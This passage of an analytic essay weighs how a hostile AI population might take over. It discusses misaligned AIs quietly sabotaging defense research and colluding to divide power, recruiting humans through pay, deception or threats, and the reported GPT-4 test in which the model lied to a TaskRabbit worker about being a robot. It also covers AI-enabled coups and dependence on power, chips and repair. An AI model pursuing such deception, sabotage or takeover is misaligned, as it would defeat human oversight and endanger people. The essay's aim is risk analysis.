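The main answer to Buterin is that AI systems would be building the defenses. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, agreed in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that a friendly AI of similar ability could foil any particular method of attack by preparing carefully. But he expects the leading companies to absorb or crush their competitors first, which would leave misaligned systems in charge of nearly all the research. Abram Demski, another commenter, added that these systems could fail to produce any defense that stood in their way, or produce a poor version of it.

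Tom Davidson, also commenting, thought people might notice. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the AI's list left out a good idea, the company would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund many impressive projects and leave out only those that would work. Some employees would suspect it but could not convince the rest. He conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI and wanted the defenses built. Davidson's check is therefore useful mainly to people who are already suspicious, and Kokotajlo's scenario assumes that the company's leaders are not.

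They also disagreed about how close a rival would have to be. Kokotajlo feared that friendly systems six months behind would lose. Davidson thought six months would matter little if it took years to build the physical means of a takeover. Lukas Finnveden raised the harder case, in which every leading system is misaligned and they agree to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them would not side with humans and expose the others, since courts and contracts could make humans' promise of payment more credible than a fellow conspirator's. Finnveden favored offering such deals but doubted that people would offer enough.

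Kokotajlo granted that a real conflict would probably be messier than the quick, clean attack in his scenario. But he argued that preventing that attack would not be enough to win the war that followed. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, he wrote, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the economies of the United States and China.

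## People as helpers, and people who refuse

Building such an army would take many people's work, at least until machines could do all of it, and people can refuse. But an AI population might get some of them to help by paying, tricking or frightening them, so eight billion people could hold it in check only if enough of them acted on the same side.

### Why rulers need obedience

Gene Sharp, an American political theorist, gave the best-known account of the power of refusal in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). A ruler depends on clerks to collect taxes, drivers to run the trains and guards to watch the prisons, so the ruler's power lasts only as long as they obey. Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, many of which work by withdrawing obedience, such as strikes and boycotts.

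*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, compares major violent and nonviolent campaigns against states between 1900 and 2006. Their data set covers 323 campaigns, according to the Harvard Gazette. They judged success by comparing each campaign's demands with what the government then did. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

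Stephan and Chenoweth explain the difference partly by size, since more people will join a movement that doesn't ask them to kill anyone. They also argue that violence against unarmed people tends to backfire on the government. Soldiers, police and civil servants are more likely to change sides when protesters don't threaten their lives, and a government is in serious trouble if it cannot rely on its security forces.

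The "3.5% rule" also comes from Chenoweth's work. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), authoritarian governments have almost always had to yield when 3.5% of the population took part in a campaign's peak event. Activists often treat this figure as a target, but Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls it a tendency and not a law. The movement in Bahrain between 2011 and 2014 failed even though over 6% of the population took part at its peak, while most successful movements never reached 3.5%. The figure may also partly measure much wider support that nobody counted, because the people in the streets are usually the "tip of the iceberg", as Chenoweth put it in a passage that the Commons Library quotes. According to Kris Yotam's wiki entry on the rule, Alexei Anisin argues that the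 underlying data set leaves out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is.

Worldwide, 3.5% would be 280 million people. There is little reason to expect that many people to succeed against an AI population, because the campaigns in the data faced governments made up of people. A strike hurts an opponent that needs the strikers' labor. Protest can win over soldiers who have relatives in the crowd or who fear what will happen to them if the government falls, but drones have no such concerns. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge in a footnote that a movement may have less leverage when it differs from its opponents in culture, religion or language, and the difference between people and machines is presumably greater than any of these. Bahrain may be a small example, since Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates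 sent forces there in 2011 that had few ties to the protesters, but one case cannot show why the movement failed.

Refusal is also difficult in gradual disempowerment because there may be no ruler to disobey. A company that refuses to use AI bears the cost alone unless its competitors refuse too.

### Conquest with local allies

History also has many cases in which a small foreign force took over a large population with help from some of that population. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a post for the research project AI Impacts, describes three of them.

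Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men to conquer an empire of several million people. Kokotajlo writes that by the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, or 80 to 200 for each Spaniard. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. The emperor Atahualpa had an army of some 40,000 nearby and felt he had little to fear, according to Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Pizarro captured him in an ambush, gave orders through him for months, and later ruled through other Inca leaders. Afonso de Albuquerque also had local allies when he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

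Kokotajlo concludes that a force with a tiny share of global resources can sometimes conquer much of the world, even if its technology and diplomacy are only somewhat better than its opponents'. For AI, he suggests imagining a war between humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers". The side with the advisers wins. By then the advisers are the real rulers, and they use the people who obey them to put down those who don't.

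Several readers replied that disease was the main reason for the Spanish victories. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, that it arrived when the conquest was well under way, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. This is a reasonable answer for Mexico, but Afonso is a weaker precedent for taking over the world, because he wanted ports and did not try to conquer the empires behind them.

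Historians dispute the idea that a small force conquered an empire. Restall (2023), in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role. The archaeologist David Carballo makes a similar case in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). The city-state of Tlaxcallan had resisted the Aztecs for decades before Cortés arrived. It first fought him, then joined him for its own purposes, providing tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, and a safe place to retreat. Carballo thinks the allies misjudged what would follow, because a victorious city-state in the region normally collected taxes and left local politics and religion alone, whereas Spain was starting to impose direct rule.

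If the historians are right, Cortés's conquest mainly shows how much a few outsiders can gain by joining a war that others already want to fight, rather than through their own cleverness. An AI population would need a similar conflict, which today's rival states might provide. It would also need to end up more powerful than its allies. The Spanish did this by breaking their treaties, and Kokotajlo thinks disease may have helped them by weakening the allies. An AI population could outgrow its allies just by running more copies.

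Britain's conquest of India followed a similar pattern. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against the ruler of Bengal's army of roughly 50,000. Clive had made a deal with one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, who held back a large part of that army. A century later, Indians still outnumbered Europeans in the Company's forces by at least five to one. By rough estimates, those forces had one to two soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, far fewer than planners recommend for controlling a population that resists. In 1857, much of the Bengal army mutinied and came close to ending British rule in northern India. But other Indian soldiers, many from Punjab, stayed with the British and helped defeat the mutiny. British rule was fragile because it relied on local people, and it survived because they did not all refuse together.

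One commenter on Kokotajlo's post asked why such takeovers are so rare today, when many countries have internal conflicts that an outsider could exploit. Suggested answers included punishment by powerful states and a lack of anything worth taking. The threat of punishment might deter an AI population less if it had spread across many countries, and an AI population that wanted chips and power stations would have something worth taking.

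### How an AI population might recruit people

Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes lists several ways AI systems could win human allies. They could manipulate or deceive people, threaten them, or sincerely promise that helpers would do better than others once AI had taken over. The AI systems would give allies inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies would use the proceeds to buy property and servers in their own names. The authorities would have trouble recognizing the danger because the property would legally belong to humans. AI systems might also threaten political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs, or persuade a government to help them defend some territory.

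Pay is the easiest of these to imagine, because most of the work would look ordinary. Someone who leases a warehouse for a client he knows only by email may never learn who the client is. In a 2023 test described in OpenAI's GPT-4 documentation, the model messaged a freelancer on TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers had set up the test and carried out some of the steps, so it is evidence that a person may accept such a job without checking, not that the model could have organized a larger project. Paid helpers are also unreliable once they understand what they are helping with. Lee, for instance, expected some workers in a secret weapons factory to report it.

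Threats could work on a few people with unusual power, but they give the victim a reason to go to the police. People who are deceived have nothing to report as long as they think they are doing their normal jobs. Deception would be especially effective where people already take instructions from software, as in the Amazon warehouse.

A recruit who receives a sincere offer knows what he is joining, and no court could make the AI population keep its word after it had won. The Tlaxcaltecs kept some autonomy for the rest of the sixteenth century, partly because they remained useful to Spain in later wars. Human allies of an AI population might lose that protection once robots could do their work. Some people would accept anyway, because they hated their own government or expected the AI population to win.

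Mass resistance needs millions of people, but an AI population could get by with far fewer helpers. If one person in a million knowingly agreed to help, it could have 8,000 human agents, which might be plenty for renting servers and signing contracts. However, an AI system that openly approached a million people to find one recruit would give up to 999,999 others a chance to report it. It would do better to look for likely recruits first, or to hide what it was asking for.

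### How well AI persuades people

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the change in participants' agreement with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

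| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had advantages. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

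AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation correlated closely with how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner gave them false information.

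The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, AI's effect on the political attitudes of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

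Hiding servers for a hostile AI is a much bigger step than changing an opinion about a policy by 13 points or giving away 21 pence. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nothing they were asked to do could get them arrested. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could recruit people as knowing traitors. It is more relevant to tasks that seem harmless, and to public opinion. An AI population could hold millions of conversations at once and repeat them before the effect wore off, although nobody knows yet whether repetition makes the effect last. It might keep a resistance movement small without winning any support for itself, by persuading people that a strike was pointless or that another group was the real enemy. People could limit this by restricting which AI systems can contact them, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect tighter identity checks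 online as AI improves.

### Armies without soldiers who can refuse

A ruler with few willing helpers has normally been unable to hold power for long. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, that AI could change this. Someone planning a coup needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and many of them may refuse. If AI systems and robots replace these people, the plotter needs far fewer people to cooperate. The ability to refuse, which Sharp saw as the source of popular power, would then disappear from the part of the state where it matters most.

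The report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describes three dangers. Developers or officials might build AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. They might give systems secret loyalties. Or a small group might have sole access to the most capable AI, which could do the planning, hacking and weapons research that once required many experts. The report focuses mainly on human plotters, such as a head of state or the head of an AI company. But the argument also applies to a hostile AI population, because an AI army would have no human soldiers who could disobey orders.

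One objection is that soldiers' refusal was never a dependable safeguard. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the army crushed the protests anyway. Refusal tends to matter when it spreads through a force, as Stephan and Chenoweth argue, and automation would make that spread impossible.

Another objection is that developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves recommend. Such systems might be more reliable than frightened conscripts. This would help against a general planning a coup, but much less if the AI systems were the danger, because people would be relying on those same systems to refuse. Having several agencies run separate forces on different AI systems could help in both cases, because one compromised system could not command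 all the forces unless the systems cooperated.

Automation is also far from complete. Even the armed vehicle that held a Ukrainian position without soldiers needed frequent servicing, so a force of such machines would stop within days if its mechanics walked out. Mechanics are a weaker check than infantry, though. There are fewer of them, so a ruler can choose them for loyalty and pay them well, and they may never see the people their machines attack.

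## Electricity, chips and repair: who can do without whom

An AI population also needs mechanics away from the battlefield. Its chips need constant electricity and frequent repairs, and it cannot grow for long without new chips. People still do most of the physical work of providing all three. But people in cities also need electricity, for water, food and medicine, and they are starting to need AI. If each side tried to withhold what the other needs, the outcome would depend on how long each could go without it.

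### The first hours without power

A chip stops computing the moment it loses power. Data centers guard against this with batteries, which typically last for minutes, and diesel generators, which commonly have a day or two of fuel on site. After that, someone has to deliver more fuel. An AI population that ran only a tenth of its chips might make two days of fuel last more than two weeks.

Losing power does less lasting harm to an AI than to a city. A trained model is a file of numbers that stays on disk when the power is off, so anyone with the disks and working chips can restart the same system months later. But a system that is completely off cannot start itself, so it stays off until a person or another machine restarts it.

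Data centers used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, and AI accounted for only part of that. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts their consumption that year at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), and the agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives a world total of 28,600 TWh. The IEA's latest forecast for data centers is 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency also tracks 93 data centers built specially for AI, with an estimated capacity of 17 gigawatts (GW) in September 2026. An AI population could therefore run on a small part of the world's power supply if it controlled the part that supplies its data centers.

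Grid connections in the United States are slow, so some developers plan to rely less on the grid by building gas plants next to their data centers. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) counted 47 GW of these projects. About a fifth had started clearing land or building, and the IEA thinks 15–27 GW of on-site gas may power data centers by 2030. Even 27 GW running nonstop all year would generate only about 237 TWh, a quarter of the forecast demand. Plans have since grown, and by August the agency had found proposals for about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to US data centers, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, though developers may never build many of them.

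A private gas plant swaps a data center's dependence on the grid for dependence on a pipeline, mechanics and spare parts. Reliable supply requires 30–70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand, and turbines are scarce. A private plant can also make a data center easier to isolate, because cutting off its gas need not black out the nearest town, though the legal power to do so is a separate matter. Batteries help less than their size suggests. The IEA expects data centers to have 20–25 GW of them by 2030, but that figure measures how much power they can deliver at once, not for how long, and they are mainly used to smooth sudden swings in demand.

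### How long people can manage

People lived without electricity for most of history, but there were far fewer of them and most lived close to their food. A modern city needs power to pump water, refrigerate food and run hospital equipment.

The blackout of April 28, 2025, cut off 55 million people, almost all of them in Spain and Portugal, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*. Digital Substation, summarizing the final report by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, reports that the cascade lasted about 90 seconds and that restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Spain had already recovered 55% of its supply by 22:55 that evening, about ten hours after the failure, according to *Blackout in Spain*.

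*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports that authorities confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Such counts can miss people who die because an outage interrupts their care. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared all deaths in Spain over three days with the number normally expected. It estimated 147 extra deaths, or about three per million inhabitants. The 95% confidence interval ran from −35 to 330, so the data are also compatible with no increase. The evidence was clearer for people aged 65 to 84, with an estimated 94 extra deaths and an interval of 63 to 125.

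Puerto Rico had a much longer outage after Hurricane Maria in 2017, and some households waited almost a year for power. The official estimate is 2,975 deaths in about six months, or roughly one in 1,100 inhabitants, though the storm itself caused some of those deaths. In both cases the rest of the world still had electricity and could send help, so neither is a good guide to a global blackout.

If electricity failed everywhere for months, which researchers call a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, food would probably become the main problem. Farms would run short of fertilizer, pesticides and fuel for machinery, and according to *No Place to Hide?*, food would also be hard to store and transport. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far crop yields would fall.

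*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* rejects storing several years of food as a protection because it would be too expensive. Building up the stores would also take years and worsen existing malnutrition. The same paper estimates that protecting the world's grids against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost around $100 billion, and protecting them against cyberattacks would add to that. It recommends a backup plan in case nobody pays for this protection or it fails.

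In American debates about protecting the grid, people often claim that losing it for a year would kill up to 90% of the population. The claim spread through congressional testimony and is hard to trace to any detailed model of who would die and when. It assumes that almost every substitute would fail, including rationing, emergency generators, moving people closer to food, and aid from abroad. Very high death tolls are harder to dismiss if the loss is permanent and worldwide. In 1900, the world fed about 1.6 billion people, a fifth of today's population, with hardly any electricity on farms and little synthetic fertilizer. Farmers now have better seeds, but far fewer draft animals and much less practice working without machines.

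A day without power usually causes few deaths, and many people could survive for months without it if help came from outside. An AI population without power or backup would stop running long before that. The comparison changes if the AI population keeps its power and loses only its repair crews.

### The decay of an unrepaired fleet

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the chips fails permanently each year and nobody repairs or replaces them. If the population starts with *N*₀ chips, the number left after *t* years is

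*N*(*t*) = *N*₀(1 − *f*)^*t*

and half are left after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − *f*) years. With *f* = 9%, that is a little over seven years.

The 9% comes from the log that Meta published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its account of training a large language model. Unexpected faults interrupted the training job 419 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty GPUs, the processors that do most of AI's calculations, and 72 to the high-bandwidth memory attached to them. The cluster had 16,384 GPUs, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). If every one of those 220 faults had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have lost 1.34% of them in 54 days, or about 9% a year. (Meta's table also gives a percentage for faulty GPUs that implies 126 faults rather than 148, which would make the rate about 8%.)

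But a single fault can interrupt a job running on thousands of GPUs, and the faulty GPU may work again after a restart. ByteDance's monitoring system recorded 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). That is about four per GPU, so most of the failures cannot have been permanent.

A newer Meta log suggests a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. Memory faults caused 155 interruptions and faulty GPU computation caused 50. At eight GPUs per server, these figures imply that about 3% of GPUs a year had one of these faults. Meta had improved the hardware by then and quickly removed faulty GPUs. An AI population without technicians might find it harder to remove them as quickly.

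Other records suggest faster decay. The team that trained the language model BLOOM saw one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs, or 14–27% a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a rate of about 30% a year, based on the Titan supercomputer's 18,688 GPUs, which lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. The replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer.

| Record | Implied yearly loss (*f*) | Years until half are left | Share left after ten years |
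|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | 3% | 23 | 74% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 9% | 7 | 39% |
| BLOOM, low end | 14% | 5 | 22% |
| BLOOM, high end | 27% | 2 | 4% |
| *GATE*, from Titan | 30% | 2 | 3% |

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but the rate varies in real machines. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 GPUs whose failure rate varied sevenfold. Weak units may fail early and leave a more reliable fleet, or all the units may start to wear out at once.

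It also counts only chips. A working chip is useless if the pump that cools it has seized or the transformer that powers its building has burned out, and one such failure can stop thousands of chips. Automation hides how much of the repair work people still do. Meta's engineers had to make a significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, because software moved the job away from broken machines. Technicians then have to repair or replace those machines, or the spares run out. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, 2025) estimated that large systems would need 5–20% more capacity than a job uses to absorb GPU failures.

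Better software could offset the loss of chips for some time. If 9% of the chips fail each year, the number of running copies stays the same as long as each remaining chip can run about 10% more copies than the year before. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, partly because of better software. Gains like these could not continue forever on old chips, but much smaller ones would offset a 9% loss. If technicians walked out, failures in cooling and power equipment would probably do damage long before chip failures did.

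### Where new chips come from

A growing AI population would eventually need new chips, and only a few firms can make the most advanced ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most leading AI chips, and two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Demand already exceeds supply. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, and its latest outlook adds chip packaging and power equipment to the bottlenecks, Asianet Newsable reports.

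This concentration gives a few governments and workforces power over the AI population's growth, but not over the chips it already has. It also makes chipmaking fragile, and a war that destroyed the leading factories would cut off new chips to human institutions that run on AI as well as to the AI population.

Some of the knowledge needed to run these factories exists only in people's heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI may be able to work out the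 rest by reading and experimenting. An AI population could run many software experiments at once, but the speed of the machines would limit its experiments on a production line.

### Self-sufficiency

Self-sufficiency is the ability of an AI population to keep itself running and growing without human labor. In a January 2026 post, Cotra proposed testing for it by asking whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Intelligence alone is not enough to pass, because a system that knows how to run a power plant still fails if people operate the plant and no robots are available to take over.

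According to her post, machines would have to maintain the power plants, the lines and the buildings that house the chips. To make new chips, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers with lithography machines. They would then have to build data centers and power sources for those chips, and build and repair the robots that do all of this. Lee adds jobs that are easy to overlook, such as climbing telephone poles to replace cables or crawling under buildings to connect them. He points out that this work is spread around the world, and that a mine in Chile needs someone on site.

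Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes. Lee doesn't think it could fall to a few thousand any time soon, because machines may do 99% of a task and still need a person on site for the rest. Neither has counted the people needed. The number matters because an AI population would have 8,000 human helpers if one person in a million joined it. They could not replace tens of millions of workers, but they might be enough if machines did everything else.

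| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI within 10 years | More likely than not | Unlikely |
| Within 20 years | No separate figure | Less than 10% |
| Median forecast | Within 10 years | 50 years |

Lee also gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. The two disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies, so she expects progress in AI to make them useful. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough, and thinks durability and repair costs may be an even bigger obstacle. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week adds to the repair work it is supposed to do. He bases this partly on sidewalk delivery robots, which six years ago seemed to him ready to spread everywhere and are still uncommon. Cotra replies that strong demand for chips gives companies a reason to automate chip production that they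 never had for lunch deliveries. That is a good reason to expect automation in chip factories, but a weaker one to expect it in mines and repair crews further up the supply chain, where she is counting on general-purpose robots.

In Scientific American, Vermeer listed self-sufficiency as one of the conditions for AI to cause human extinction, but an AI population might not need it to take power. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while people still did important physical work for them. Lee agrees that people wearing cameras and earpieces could in theory carry out an AI's instructions at least a decade before robots could replace them, though he hopes they would refuse.

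### How embedding reverses the leverage

As long as an AI population needs tens of millions of human workers, those workers could stop it by walking out. A government could stop it faster by cutting the power. But either threat works only if people can withstand the harm that carrying it out would do to them, and that harm grows as a country depends more on AI.

Suppose a country's AI systems decide which power plants run, order chemicals for the waterworks and send medicine to hospitals. The government discovers that the systems are hostile and disconnects their data centers. The pumps and trucks still work, but nobody knows where to send the trucks or how to plan the water company's orders. The shutdown has to last until people can do this work themselves or have other software they trust. A month without power may only delay the AI by a month, but if a city runs out of clean water or medicine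 before replacements are ready, the government will be under great pressure to turn the AI back on.

Data centers need electricity, and grid operators may come to need AI to supply it. If people cut off the AI and the grid then failed, they would have to restart the grid without the system that normally ran it. After the 2025 Iberian blackout, human operators restored supply within a day with help from neighboring grids, but a later generation used to relying on AI might have much less practice.

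An AI population that still needs tens of millions of human workers could not safely let those workers' cities collapse, so each side would have leverage over the other. Once it needs only a few thousand, people lose most of that protection. Embedding AI in essential systems therefore weakens the human position most when automation is also reducing the number of workers that AI needs.

The energy industry has been slow to adopt AI. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using more of it. The agency thinks the industry is missing many opportunities, but this slow adoption would protect humans in a conflict with AIs.

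In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), RAND researcher Brian Jackson expects accidents even if no AI system is hostile. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another and that leave little time to correct mistakes. The 2025 Iberian blackout fits this description fairly well. Its investigators blamed many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*). Jackson expects AI agents to connect such systems more tightly and to act faster than people can respond.

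Jackson's remedy is resilience, the ability to withstand a failure and recover from it. Against a hostile AI, this would mean keeping staff who can run essential services by hand, simpler software on separate machines, and enough supplies to last until the staff have taken over. Regular drills would show whether these measures work. But a firm pays for idle staff and duplicate equipment every day, while a competitor without them can charge less. Jackson answers that resilience can be an advantage, since a country that limits the damage from AI failures may overtake one that adopted AI earlier. His argument holds if failures are frequent enough for the savings to show. But the AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario mostly behave well until they attack, so firms that had cut their backup staff would look better run for years.

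## Factories, robots and weapons

Backup staff can run a waterworks by hand only if its machines still respond to them, and the same is true of factories and weapons. Owning a machine means having legal title to it. Operating it means deciding what it does from minute to minute. Overriding it on site means stopping it or running it by hand, whatever its software is doing. A carmaker may own a welding robot, leave its operation to another firm's software, and still have an emergency stop beside it that cuts power to its motors through a separate safety circuit. But someone has to be in the building to press the button, and the robot does no welding while it is stopped.

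An AI population could reduce the human lead in machines by building its own or by coming to direct the ones people have built. Building its own would probably take much longer.

### Robots and drones in 2025 and 2026

Factories had about five million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). Sözcü's *Dünyada fabrikalarda çalışan robot sayısı rekor kırdı*, which uses the same data, reports that 603,000 were installed that year. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%, and Chinese companies made more than half of those. The United States installed about 38,500 and Japan about 36,000. The IFR expects 806,000 installations in 2029, and at that rate of growth annual installations would double in nine or ten years. Most industrial robots are arms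 bolted to a factory floor, so they could not guard a street, but they help make vehicles that could.

Counts of humanoid robots depend on the definition. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 sold in 2025, but included only full-size models over 140 cm tall for commercial and professional work (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, puts production at about 16,000. The research firm Counterpoint gives the same total, with over 80% of installations in China and the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree in the lead (1001rss, *China dominates global humanoid robot market with over 80% of installations*).

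American companies have promised more than they have delivered. Tesla planned to make 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. By July 2026 it had not disclosed any verified units from its new production line, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Bank of America still forecasts worldwide shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030.

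Denain and Rivière also estimated how quickly output of each kind of robot has been growing.

| Machine | Output in 2025 | Doubling time on the 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones of all kinds | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

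The drones include more than two million first-person-view drones a year. A pilot steers each one through an onboard camera, usually to crash it into a target. Two million is probably too low for 2025, since Ukraine's defense ministry alone planned to buy about 4.5 million that year. Ukraine and Russia make and use most of these weapons, and both depend heavily on Chinese parts.

### What robots can do without help

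Wheeled robots carry goods across mapped warehouse floors. Industrial arms weld and paint more precisely than people, provided that engineers have arranged their surroundings in advance. Robots do much worse with unfamiliar places and objects. Most uses of humanoids are still specialized and often need a person to control the robot remotely, according to the International Federation of Robotics, as reported by LiveNews.co.nz. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, said that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, because buyers wanted them for research or to collect data for training AI. Carmakers were testing them in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" per plant, she said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

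Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that robots mainly lack good control, and that their bodies are already adequate for a great deal of work. He points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that surgeons operate through them. AI systems can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. He concludes that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

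If he is right, the AI remote workers that Karnofsky imagines would need no further breakthrough to do physical work. But a surgical manipulator is an expensive machine with technicians close by. It proves that skilled work at a distance is possible, but it is little evidence that a cheap robot could do such work for years. Lee's doubts about hands and repair costs apply to cheap robots.

### Converting factories

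American industry in the Second World War is the usual precedent for a rapid increase in output. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, nearly 48,000 in 1942 and about 96,000 in 1944. The eightfold rise in the first two years was partly due to car companies switching to making aircraft and their parts. Denain and Rivière note that synthetic rubber, which had almost no existing plants to build on, took four years to become an industry even with government money and wartime urgency.

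In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd uses weight to estimate how many humanoid robots the world's car factories could make if they were converted. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each is 135 billion kg of machinery. If the converted factories produced half that weight in 80-kg robots, they would make about 840 million robots a year.

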